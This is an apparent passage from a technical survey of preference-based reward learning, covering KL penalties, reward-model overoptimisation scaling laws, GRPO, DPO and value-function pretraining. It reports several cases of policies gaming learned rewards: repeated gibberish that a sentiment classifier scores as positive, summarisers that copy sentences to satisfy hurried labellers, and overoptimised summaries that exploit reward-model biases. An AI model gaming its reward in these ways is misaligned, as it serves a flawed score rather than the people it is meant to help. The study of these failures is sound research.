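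How a system combines old and new rewards also matters. Cao and colleagues took a reward learned from demonstrations and trained the same network further on comparisons. Success on the button task stalled at 20%, but it reached 100% when they left the old reward unchanged and learned a separate correction. The warm start in *RIME* helped even though it also trains one network on two objectives in turn. One possible reason for the difference is that a reward learned from demonstrations can be badly wrong in situations the demonstrations don't cover, while the novelty reward covers everything the agent has visited.

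In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that already has a complete reward model and needs to change its style. In their main example, a robot arm can close a drawer, and 200 new comparisons favour doing so from the right. Ordinary further training fitted the reward model to those labels but erased much of the old reward. High scores remained only in a narrow region, and an agent trained on them might push the table from the right and leave the drawer open. The researchers call this catastrophic reward forgetting. The problem of early training returns because a few labels again determine how the network scores behaviour they do not cover.

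FLoRA freezes the old weights and adds a small adjustable part to each hidden layer. A layer connecting 256 units to 256 others has 65,536 weights. FLoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, 256 by 16 and 16 by 256, which have 8,192 weights in total. One matrix starts at zero, so the reward is unchanged until the first new label. After that, the labels can change the scores only in the limited ways the thin matrices allow.

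With 20 to 400 new labels, FLoRA's combined gain in original and new rewards was on average 21% larger than SURF's. Its advantage over ordinary further training was often greater. On the button task with 200 labels, FLoRA's return on the original task was 1,044, compared with 210 for ordinary further training. But FLoRA can also make the robot slow to adapt. On the drawer task with 200 labels, it kept more of the old skill than ordinary further training but followed the new preference less well. A fourth method, which mixed the old labels with the new ones, kept as much of the original skill as FLoRA on the button task and adapted better, but it requires the old labels.

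Marta and colleagues also tested the adapted policies on real robots. A four-legged robot that had to follow a person reached its goal in 65% of 20 trials with FLoRA, 75% with SURF and 10% with ordinary further training. It nearly collided with something in 10% of trials with FLoRA, 40% with SURF and 20% with ordinary further training. In the drawer test, none of the methods closed the drawer completely. FLoRA has to start from a good reward model, and building those models took between 500 and 20,000 labels, so it can't help with a robot's first task.

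### Synthetic and human labels

Most of this evidence shows that a method can recover a formula from a program's answers. This is true of PEBBLE's learning curves and ablation, *B-Pref*, the grids of Verma and Kambhampati, and the main results of *RIME* and Cao and colleagues. It is also true of FLoRA's tests on real robots, where a program answered the comparisons in simulation. Marta and colleagues say they saw no difference when they answered the comparisons themselves.

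The tests with people are small, and the labellers often know what the method needs. In *LEMUR* (2026), the researchers again gave the human labels themselves, which the paper describes as following earlier practice. They present the result as a demonstration that the method can work. The students in *RIME* are more like ordinary users, but there were only five.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares synthetic and human labels on seven sets of recorded behaviour. The average score was 78.6 with synthetic labels and 75.5 with human ones. Most of the drop came from the two walking datasets, one of which fell from 108 to 91. The recordings were complete before anyone labelled them, so the agent, unlike PEBBLE's after the switch, could not respond to an early mistake by producing more of the same behaviour.

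## Language models, 2019–2020: holding the agent near its starting point

A pretrained language model already writes fluent text, so people can usefully compare its answers from the start, whereas PEBBLE's robots first had to learn to move. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the 2017 approach to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

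The reward model also starts as a pretrained language model and trains on a first batch of labels before the policy changes, so its scores should be most reliable at the policy's first update. Ziegler and colleagues made only one pass over those labels to keep the reward model from memorising them, whereas the 2017 Atari warm-up made 200 passes.

However, training can now destroy the policy's initial fluency. Nearly all the texts that people compare are fluent, so their choices contain almost no evidence that gibberish is bad. Ziegler and colleagues showed how a policy exploits such a gap when nothing holds it near its starting point. Its reward came from a classifier that separates positive from negative Amazon reviews. For every prompt printed in the paper, the policy produced the same string of words, including "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated this output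 99.97% likely to be positive. With a bonus for varied output, the policy produced different gibberish. More labels from the same classifier would not have helped, because the flaw lay in the classifier itself.

### A deduction for leaving the start

The remedy is to subtract something from the reward when the policy departs from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

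Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. The policy gives the answer with probability π(y|x), and the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before training, gives it with probability π_ref(y|x). The weight β scales the deduction for departing from the reference model. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the deduction equals β times the KL divergence, so it is called the KL penalty. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats.

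Suppose β is 0.05. Answer A has a raw score of 2.0, but the policy has become a million times as likely as the reference model to give it. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the deduction is 0.05 × 13.8 = 0.69, which leaves A with 1.31. Answer B has a raw score of only 1.5, but the policy is just twice as likely as the reference model to give it, so the deduction is 0.03 and B's final score is 1.47, higher than A's. Over an answer of 48 tokens (words or parts of words), an average factor of only 1.33 per token is enough to make the whole answer a million times as likely.

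If the policy is less likely than the reference model to give an answer, the logarithm is negative and the deduction becomes a bonus. The penalty therefore also discourages the policy from settling on a single answer, as the entropy bonus did for the Atari agents.

At the first update the policy and the reference model are identical, so the deduction is zero for every answer. The penalty cannot stop the policy from starting to follow a wrong score, but it limits how far the policy goes. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for where training would end if it reached the optimum. The probability of each answer would be proportional to

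π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β at 0.1, the value used for news summaries, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of answer by a point and scores everything else the same. If the reference model gives that kind of answer one time in a thousand, the fully trained policy will give it 96% of the time. If the reference model gives it one time in a billion, the policy will give it about one time in 45,000. The penalty therefore blocks exploits that the reference model would almost never write, such as gibberish, but offers little protection against faults that already appear occasionally in the reference model's answers.

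### Setting the strength of the penalty

The effect of a given β depends on how spread out the reward scores are. If they were five times as spread out, the same β would restrain the policy only a fifth as much. Ziegler and colleagues therefore shift and rescale the reward so that the starting model's answers have an average score of 0 and a variance of 1. In some runs they retrain the reward model repeatedly, each time with a new random last layer, and without the rescaling each retraining could change the effective strength of the penalty. With this normalization, the fixed score of −1 for summaries that lack a line break in the required place is one standard deviation below the starting model's average.

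*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) continued this work with larger models and a different zero point for the reward model's scores. It shifted the scores so that summaries written by people average 0. A positive score therefore means that the reward model rates a summary above the average human-written one.

Even with the same β, runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different distances from the start. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose the distance and let a program adjust β after each update:

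error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

The target was 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. With a target of 10, a policy at 15 nats has an error of 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so the penalty weight β rises by 2%. At 9 nats, β falls by 1%. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates.

This rule makes runs comparable, but it does not protect the policy early in training. The policy begins at its starting point, so the rule lowers β by 2% per update until the policy's distance from that point is close to the target. The rule does not depend on how reliable the reward model is.

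### Labels collected once or throughout training

In 2018, new Atari agents trained on a frozen reward model sometimes failed badly. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether language models have the same problem. In one version, people labelled only the starting model's text, and the reward model stayed frozen while the policy trained. In the other, people kept labelling the current policy's text, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. New labels came fastest at the beginning, with three quarters of them scheduled for the first half of the run. The policy's training paused whenever labelling fell behind schedule, unlike in 2017, when the agent never waited for labels once it had started training.

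Freezing the reward model made little difference on the style tasks. When each task had 5,000 labels, judges chose the frozen-reward version 50% of the time for cheerful text and 48% for descriptive text. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need little data. The policies also stayed within about 10 nats of the text people had labelled, which probably helped.

When summarisers were trained with 60,000 labels, judges preferred the online version for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) The version with the frozen reward often got facts wrong. However, training runs vary considerably, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that the gain they measured with an automatic score may be largely noise. In the same round of judging, a Reddit summariser trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which is hard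 to explain except by variation between runs.

Online labelling also made the work harder because a bug in any part of the system stopped all of it. By the time the labelling company had identified a careless worker, the reward model had already trained on some of that worker's answers. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels in batches between training runs would be better, and the 2020 project did so.

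### Summarisers that learned to copy

The 2019 summarisers trained with online labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Judges still preferred their summaries to ones written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. However, judges preferred simply taking the first three sentences of the text over the trained policy's summaries 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

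The labellers' instructions told them to mark down inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Labellers could quickly check whether a sentence appeared in the source, so those who wanted to work fast could use copying as a test of accuracy. Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 from each source and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The reward model had probably learned the labellers' choices well, but those choices did not match what the researchers wanted, so more labels from the same people would have reinforced the copying.

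The KL penalty could do little here, because the starting model already copied some of the time. If the starting model copied in one answer out of twenty, a policy that always copied would have moved only ln 20, or 3.0 nats, away from it. With β at 0.1, the penalty would be only 0.3 points of reward. Changing the starting point had more effect. When the policy first learned to imitate human summaries and then trained on the reward, it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, though only 11 of 30 summaries were accurate on Reddit and 20 of 30 on news.

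A programming error exposed the same weakness. In one of the style experiments, it reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the policy was trained to earn low ratings while staying close to natural language. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Without the penalty, the result would probably have been gibberish, but the penalty does not stop a model from producing fluent text that people asked it to avoid.

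### Where human preference turns

Stiennon and colleagues dealt with the labelling problem by training their labellers closely, answering their questions in a shared chat room and giving them regular feedback. On a test set of pairs, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. The policy started from a model trained to imitate Reddit users' own summaries. With β at 0.05, a policy with 1.3 billion parameters beat the human summaries in 61% of comparisons. An imitation model at least five times as large (ten times, by the paper's description) beat them in 43%.

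"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) also tested how far a policy can follow the reward model before the scores stop being useful. The researchers trained policies against an earlier version of the reward model, using different values of β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Labellers then compared the results with the human-written summaries. Policies that had moved a little wrote better summaries than the starting model. Those that had moved further wrote worse ones, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. Among the policies that had moved furthest, higher scores went with lower human preference.

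With the same reward model and starting model, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the distance by five, from 3.8 to 19.0 nats. A β of 0.07 gave 9.4 nats. The overoptimised summaries printed in the paper come from a policy at 250 nats. Over a 48-token summary, 19 nats means that the policy makes its chosen tokens about 1.5 times as likely as the starting model does, on a geometric average. At 250 nats the factor is about 180.

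One of these summaries describes a post by a man who wants to take up gymnastics. It begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and, like most of the others, ends with a plea for help. Unlike the gibberish of 2019, the summaries still give the rough gist of each post.

Another test in the paper suggests where the pleas came from. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset concern relationships, and many of them ask for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. Their final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher in 66% of cases, compared with only about 25% for the larger one. The earlier reward model was also small and may have had the same bias, which a weakly restrained policy would then have exaggerated.

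The experiment compares finished policies trained with different penalties rather than stages of one run. It shows that too weak a penalty does harm, but not whether a penalty improves the best attainable result. The safe distance from the starting model also depends on the method. Choosing the highest-reward answer out of 512 moves the output only 5.2 nats from the starting model. At the same average reward, people judged answers chosen this way about as good as those from trained policies, which had moved further.

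### When the value function causes the damage

In the 2019 system, the policy and the value function shared one network. Stiennon and colleagues separated them because updates to the value function could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. A new value function makes large errors, and correcting them in a shared network also changes the layers the policy uses to generate text. With separate networks, the policy reached a clearly higher score from the reward model. This shows that the policy trained better, but people may not have liked its summaries more. The change requires memory for another full-sized network.

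Stiennon and colleagues started the value function from the reward model's weights, a natural choice because both networks read a text and output a number. This worked for summaries of up to 48 tokens. It can fail when a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, as Yuan, Yue and colleagues found with mathematical problems in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025). They used a program to check the final answer and give a reward of +1 or −1, and they set β to 0 because a policy cannot hack such a rule the way it hacks a learned reward. But with ordinary PPO, the model's answers became much shorter as soon as training began, and its results got worse.

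The cause lies in what a reward model learns. It trains only on complete answers, and it tends to give an unfinished answer a lower score the more is missing. A value function should instead predict the final reward from any point in the answer. If it starts as a copy of the reward model, its estimate rises as the answer gets longer, so each new token appears to improve matters. PPO calculates the advantage of a token at position t from these estimates V and the rewards r:

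A(t) = Σ λ^l × [r(t+l) + V(t+l+1) − V(t+l)]

The sum runs over the remaining steps, l = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and λ, usually 0.95, gives later steps less weight. Suppose an answer of 100 tokens earns a final reward of 0, and the correct value is 0 throughout, but the value estimate climbs evenly from −1 to 0. Each step then adds 0.01 before weighting. The first token gets an advantage of 0.20 and the last one 0.01, although both should get 0. Yuan and colleagues measured this kind of bias towards early tokens and argue that it pushes the model towards short answers.

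Their remedy resembles the reward warm-up of 2017, but it trains the value function instead of the reward model. Before training the policy, they hold it fixed, have it write answers, and train the value function to predict the final rewards. They also set λ to 1 when training the value function, because at 0.95 the final reward keeps only 0.6% of its weight 100 tokens before the end. They keep λ below 1 for the policy, which makes its updates less noisy.

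The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. All four methods start from the same 32-billion-parameter model and have the same limit on text length.

| Method | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained value function | 29.4% |
| PPO with a pretrained value function and a separate λ | 41.9% |
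| GRPO, which has no value function | 35.8% |

The paper's introduction reports a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but the higher figure comes from runs that allowed longer texts. More value pretraining did not always help. In another test, the model solved 20.6% of the problems after 50 steps of it, 30.1% after 100 and 25.1% after 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting after 100 steps, though chance may explain part of the drop.

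Later work has kept the idea and changed the details. In *VAPO* (2025), Yue, Yuan and colleagues combined seven changes to PPO and again outperformed methods without a value function. *VASPO* (2026) describes a value function that starts from the policy's weights and then trains for two passes on the policy's answers. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) instead describes how to train the reward model so that it can also serve as a value function, which would remove the objection to the 2020 starting point.

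Coverage also matters for value functions. *Le Critique* (2026) proposes pretraining them on answers from several policies so they stay accurate when the policy changes. In *S3AC* (2026), a value function pretrained this way predicted better early in training than one pretrained on a single policy's answers. The gap narrowed later, and the two also had different amounts of data. *S3AC* also reports that starting the value function's last layer with smaller random weights cut its early loss from 0.72 to 0.45.

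### Methods without a value function

Many current systems avoid these problems by having no value function. The best-known method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how it compares with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

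According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), reinforcement learning for reasoning has converged on this kind of design. It saves the memory and computation of a second large network, and a poorly initialized value function can no longer disrupt the policy. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't affect training, because subtracting the average reward cancels it.

The reward model's errors remain, and the division can magnify them. Four answers with rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, the same as answers with rewards of −1, 0, 0 and 1. A gap of 0.02, which may be pure error in a learned reward, affects the policy update as much as a gap of 2. The 2017 system ran the same risk when it rescaled the scores of an untrained reward model. *OR Else* (2026) notes more generally that the quality of the estimate depends on the size of the group and the variety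 of its rewards.

GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss that trains the policy. One reason to prefer this, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is that PPO's penalty adds up token by token and so may discourage long answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that putting the usual log ratio in the reward gives an unbiased gradient and stable training. Putting GRPO's estimate of the divergence in the loss gives a biased gradient, but training is still stable. When GRPO's estimate was put in the reward instead, training collapsed.

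Some methods hold the policy less tightly. *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each iteration, so the penalty limits the change within an iteration but not the total change since the start of training. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits the penalty for simplicity and to save memory. Omitting it is easier to justify when a program checks the answers than when the reward is learned, because the penalty keeps the policy near text that people have labelled.

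*Unlocking the Critic* froze a value function that had learned to predict whether mathematical answers were correct, then used its predictions as the only reward for training a policy. The policy at first outperformed one trained with the actual checker, but later lost that gain. The value function's scores were biased by length, which the policy could exploit. Correcting for length and reducing each score to pass or fail prevented this.

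## How many comparisons a reward model needs before it can be optimised

The summarisation experiments of 2020 showed that a policy can be optimised too far against a reward model, but not how this risk depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Measuring that with human labels is expensive, because each point on a curve needs another reward model, another optimised policy and enough human judgments to detect a small difference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a program in place of human labellers.

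### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. OpenAI had trained this gold reward model on human comparisons for its InstructGPT models. The researchers used it to label pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels and tested them on another 10,000.

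The researchers then optimised answers against each small reward model, using both reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling, and measured the results with the gold reward model. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest, so a larger n means stronger optimisation.

The gold reward model makes mistakes. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it gave "A sponge" a score of 0.48 and a laboured answer about a pothole damaging passing vehicles 0.55. The experiment measures how well small reward models recover the larger gold model's scores. It doesn't measure any gap between those scores and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call its main limitation.

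### Near chance below 2,000 comparisons

A reward model that has learned nothing gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of winning, which makes its loss ln 2, or about 0.693. Reward models of every size in the study stayed close to that loss on test comparisons when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimising against them barely improved the gold score. The researchers left out two even smaller reward models that did little better than chance.

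| Training data | Loss | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

A well-calibrated reward model that is equally confident about every pair would have a loss of 0.686 if it picked the right answer 56% of the time, and 0.655 if it did so 64% of the time.

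The second row tests whether the reward models just needed more updates. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons give as many updates as one pass through 8,000, but the extra passes didn't change the gold score, so repeating the first labels was no substitute for collecting new ones. The 2017 Atari warm-up relied on repeating labels, but its networks started from random weights and probably needed the repetition more than pretrained language models do.

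Above the threshold, every reward model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Policies reached higher gold scores and overoptimised less. The larger reward models did not cross the threshold much earlier than the small ones. Gao and colleagues warn that this result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artefact of the setup.

They also suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of how they reached that loss. If so, a developer could make up for a shortage of labels by using a larger reward model. The evidence for this hypothesis was weak, and with fewer than 2,000 comparisons a larger model brought almost no improvement.

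### How far a policy can follow the reward

To describe what happens as optimisation gets stronger, Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R, set to zero at the start, followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α reflects how much the policy gains as it moves away from the start, and β how quickly errors in the reward model eat into that gain. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows directly from the number of samples:

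KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats. Picking the best of about 147 answers produces this divergence.

| Samples (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

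Sixteen samples bring 90% of the possible gain. If β doubles to 0.5, the peak moves to d = 1, or about six samples, and is half as high. Optimisation against a worse reward model therefore gains less and has to stop earlier.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. The formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the results they had already seen.

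With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a gold score of 1.36, where d = e, or 2.72, and the KL divergence is 7.4. The score returns to zero at a divergence of about 55. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near the start. It therefore can't be used to predict the effect of a policy's first updates, when the reward may be least reliable.

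Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain. Plotting gold score against learned score made the two methods look more alike, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. A KL limit that is safe for one method therefore can't be carried over to the other.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, and the decline was smooth enough to predict the peak for a given size. More data also helped, but α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data, so the paper gives no formula for how much further a policy can be optimised with twice as many labels. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

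Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the curves to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, the longer answer may be the better one in every labelled pair, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed errors would not explain the decline, because picking answers with higher scores would still help on average.

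### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies with several penalty weights, against a reward model of the same size. The gold score at a given KL distance from the initial policy was the same whatever the weight. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early.

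The penalty did not raise the best attainable result here, a possibility the 2020 summarisation experiment had left open. It did raise the *learned* score at a given distance, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, but the researchers could not explain why.

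Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend heavily on the training settings. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given distance, the opposite of what they measured.

### Low test error can hide a large loss

A reward model with enough data to predict test comparisons well may still be unsafe to optimise. Liu and colleagues describe how its average error can be small while regret is large, where regret is how much worse the chosen behaviour is than the best available. This problem is known as the error-regret mismatch.

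Suppose 99.9% of a policy's answers are ordinary, with true worth spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them exactly right. The remaining 0.1% share a defect that makes them worth −5, but the reward model scores them +5. The average error is 0.001 × 10, or 0.01. About one random pair in 500 contains a defective answer, so the reward model gets at least 99.8% of test comparisons right. Best-of-n sampling gives the following results.

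| Samples (n) | Chance of picking a defective answer | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.37 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.53 | −2.79 |

The true reward rises and then collapses, although the reward model never changes and its test accuracy is nearly perfect. A training set of 2,000 random pairs would contain about four with a defective answer, so such an error could easily remain after the training set reaches the threshold size.

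Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can be just as abrupt. By Ziegler and colleagues' formula for a fully trained policy, halving the penalty weight from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of defective answers in this example from 8% to 87% of the output. Because that formula is exponential in the reward, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) assesses reward models by an exponentially weighted prediction error, which counts errors on high-scoring answers far more than an ordinary test does.

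More labels of the same kind may not solve this. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers is an inconsistent estimate once the policy has changed, so even unlimited data may not make it accurate for the new policy.

The mismatch does not arise if the error is small for *every* answer. If no score is off by more than 0.01, the top-scoring answer can be at most 0.02 worse than the best one. A small average error is also enough when optimisation is weak. Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, so an average error of 0.01 lowers the average true reward by at most 2 × n × 0.01 compared with picking by the true reward. This limit is 0.08 for four samples but 20 for 1,000, which guarantees nothing in this example. A policy that has barely moved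 from its labelled answers is therefore fairly safe, if the reward model is accurate on those answers.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly, which is another reason test accuracy is a poor guide. Scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 may put three answers in the right order, but differences this small produce only small updates to the policy. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance in scores, so the minimum time rises tenfold if the variance is a thousand times smaller. In their experiments, a learned reward sometimes trained a policy better than the true reward did, because it separated the answers more.

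The choice of test prompts also matters when measuring a reward model's accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared how much different reward models improved several language models in training. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, correlated negatively with that improvement, while accuracy on the policy's training prompts predicted it much better.

### Training directly on preferences

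Some methods have no separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It takes the formula for the fully trained policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

Here β is again the penalty weight. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant and gives a loss for each comparison between a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l:

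m = β log [π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)]

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

In direct alignment algorithms, the policy is its own reward model, so developers can't finish training the reward model before the policy starts to rely on it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether these algorithms also overoptimise. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty weights. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

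Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, much as it does when a policy is trained against a separate reward model. Runs with a weak penalty often peaked after only a quarter of the first pass through the data, then got worse as they trained on new comparisons. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no overoptimisation.

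Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these results with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. But a parabola in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as their curve, so the results confirm a rise and then a fall but don't determine the exact formula.

This happens because the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two compared answers change relative to each other. If β is 0.1, and the preferred answer becomes half as likely as before while the rejected one becomes a twentieth as likely, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58 even though both answers have become less likely. The probability they lose must go to other answers, which nobody has compared.

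Rafailov and colleagues saw this in a small artificial task with a single comparison. All three methods made both compared sequences less likely and gave substantial probability to some sequences that were not in the data. In the summarisation runs, a policy's accuracy at ranking comparisons barely predicted the quality of its summaries once the researchers controlled for model size.

Good coverage can limit the damage. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) bounds regret by the squared error on the data times a coverage factor, divided by the penalty weight. The factor is the largest ratio between how often the best policy gives an answer and how often the data contain it. If that policy gives an answer in half of all cases and the data contain it once in a thousand, the factor is at least 500, so the bound allows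 a large regret even when the error is small.

### A refit with up to 300,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the largest KL divergence the policy may reach, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

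The argument starts from the simplifying assumption that the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so even a perfect learner can do no better than pick the best labelled answer that suits the prompt. The highest of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number, which gives the first part of the formula. The second part comes from the limit on how far the policy can move.

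Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the first part of the formula by only 41%. The useful KL budget grows with log M, so every tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3 nats. The formula does not determine the starting budget, which depends on how far labels for one prompt carry over to others. It also does not account for how real reward models extrapolate to unlabelled answers, sometimes badly.

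In the experiments, a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. For each of these smaller models, the researchers found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest reward model, the new formula explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, which is too close for the data to clearly favour either. Growth in proportion to √M explained only 80%. The pattern still held, though slightly less closely, when random noise changed a third of the labels.

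The peaks lay close to a smooth curve from 600 comparisons upwards, which makes a sudden jump near 2,000 unlikely. These reward models started from newer and mostly larger language models than those of 2022, which may be why they could learn from fewer labels. The way the datasets grew may also matter, because each prompt came with 300 comparisons and so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Aouad and colleagues did not test human labels or actual policy training.

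### Why 2,000 is not a general rule

The threshold of 2,000 comes from one family of language models, one mixture of prompts and one program's labels. It marks where the reward models began to beat chance on that mixture, which is a much lower standard than being safe to optimise. Simpler tasks need fewer labels. PEBBLE taught a simulated robot to backflip using 50 comparisons, because a few joint angles and speeds are far easier to score than answers to arbitrary instructions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes general-purpose reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs.

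The number of comparisons needed also depends on label quality. The 2022 gold reward model's labels were always consistent, but *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the pairs in open datasets may be mislabelled. If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, each carries at most 0.28 bits of information instead of 1, so by that measure it takes about 7,200 of them to match 2,000 clean ones. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in a carefully curated dataset, a standard reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark fell from 84% to 69%, and when they flipped 40%, it fell to 61%.

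The number of comparisons needed also depends on which answers are paired. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) describes pairing the best of N answers with either a random one or the worst. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though generating the answers took twice as much computation. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) collected simulated labels while the policy was training and chose pairs on which the reward model was uncertain. Their system used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a conventional system that used 200,000 labels, all collected on the starting policy's answers.

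Developers can look for the limit on their own task without a gold reward model. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against only one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. But two reward models trained on the same kind of data can make the same mistake. Both might score the defective answers in the example +5, and the check would not reveal the error.

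## Several reward models at once: lowering the reward where they disagree

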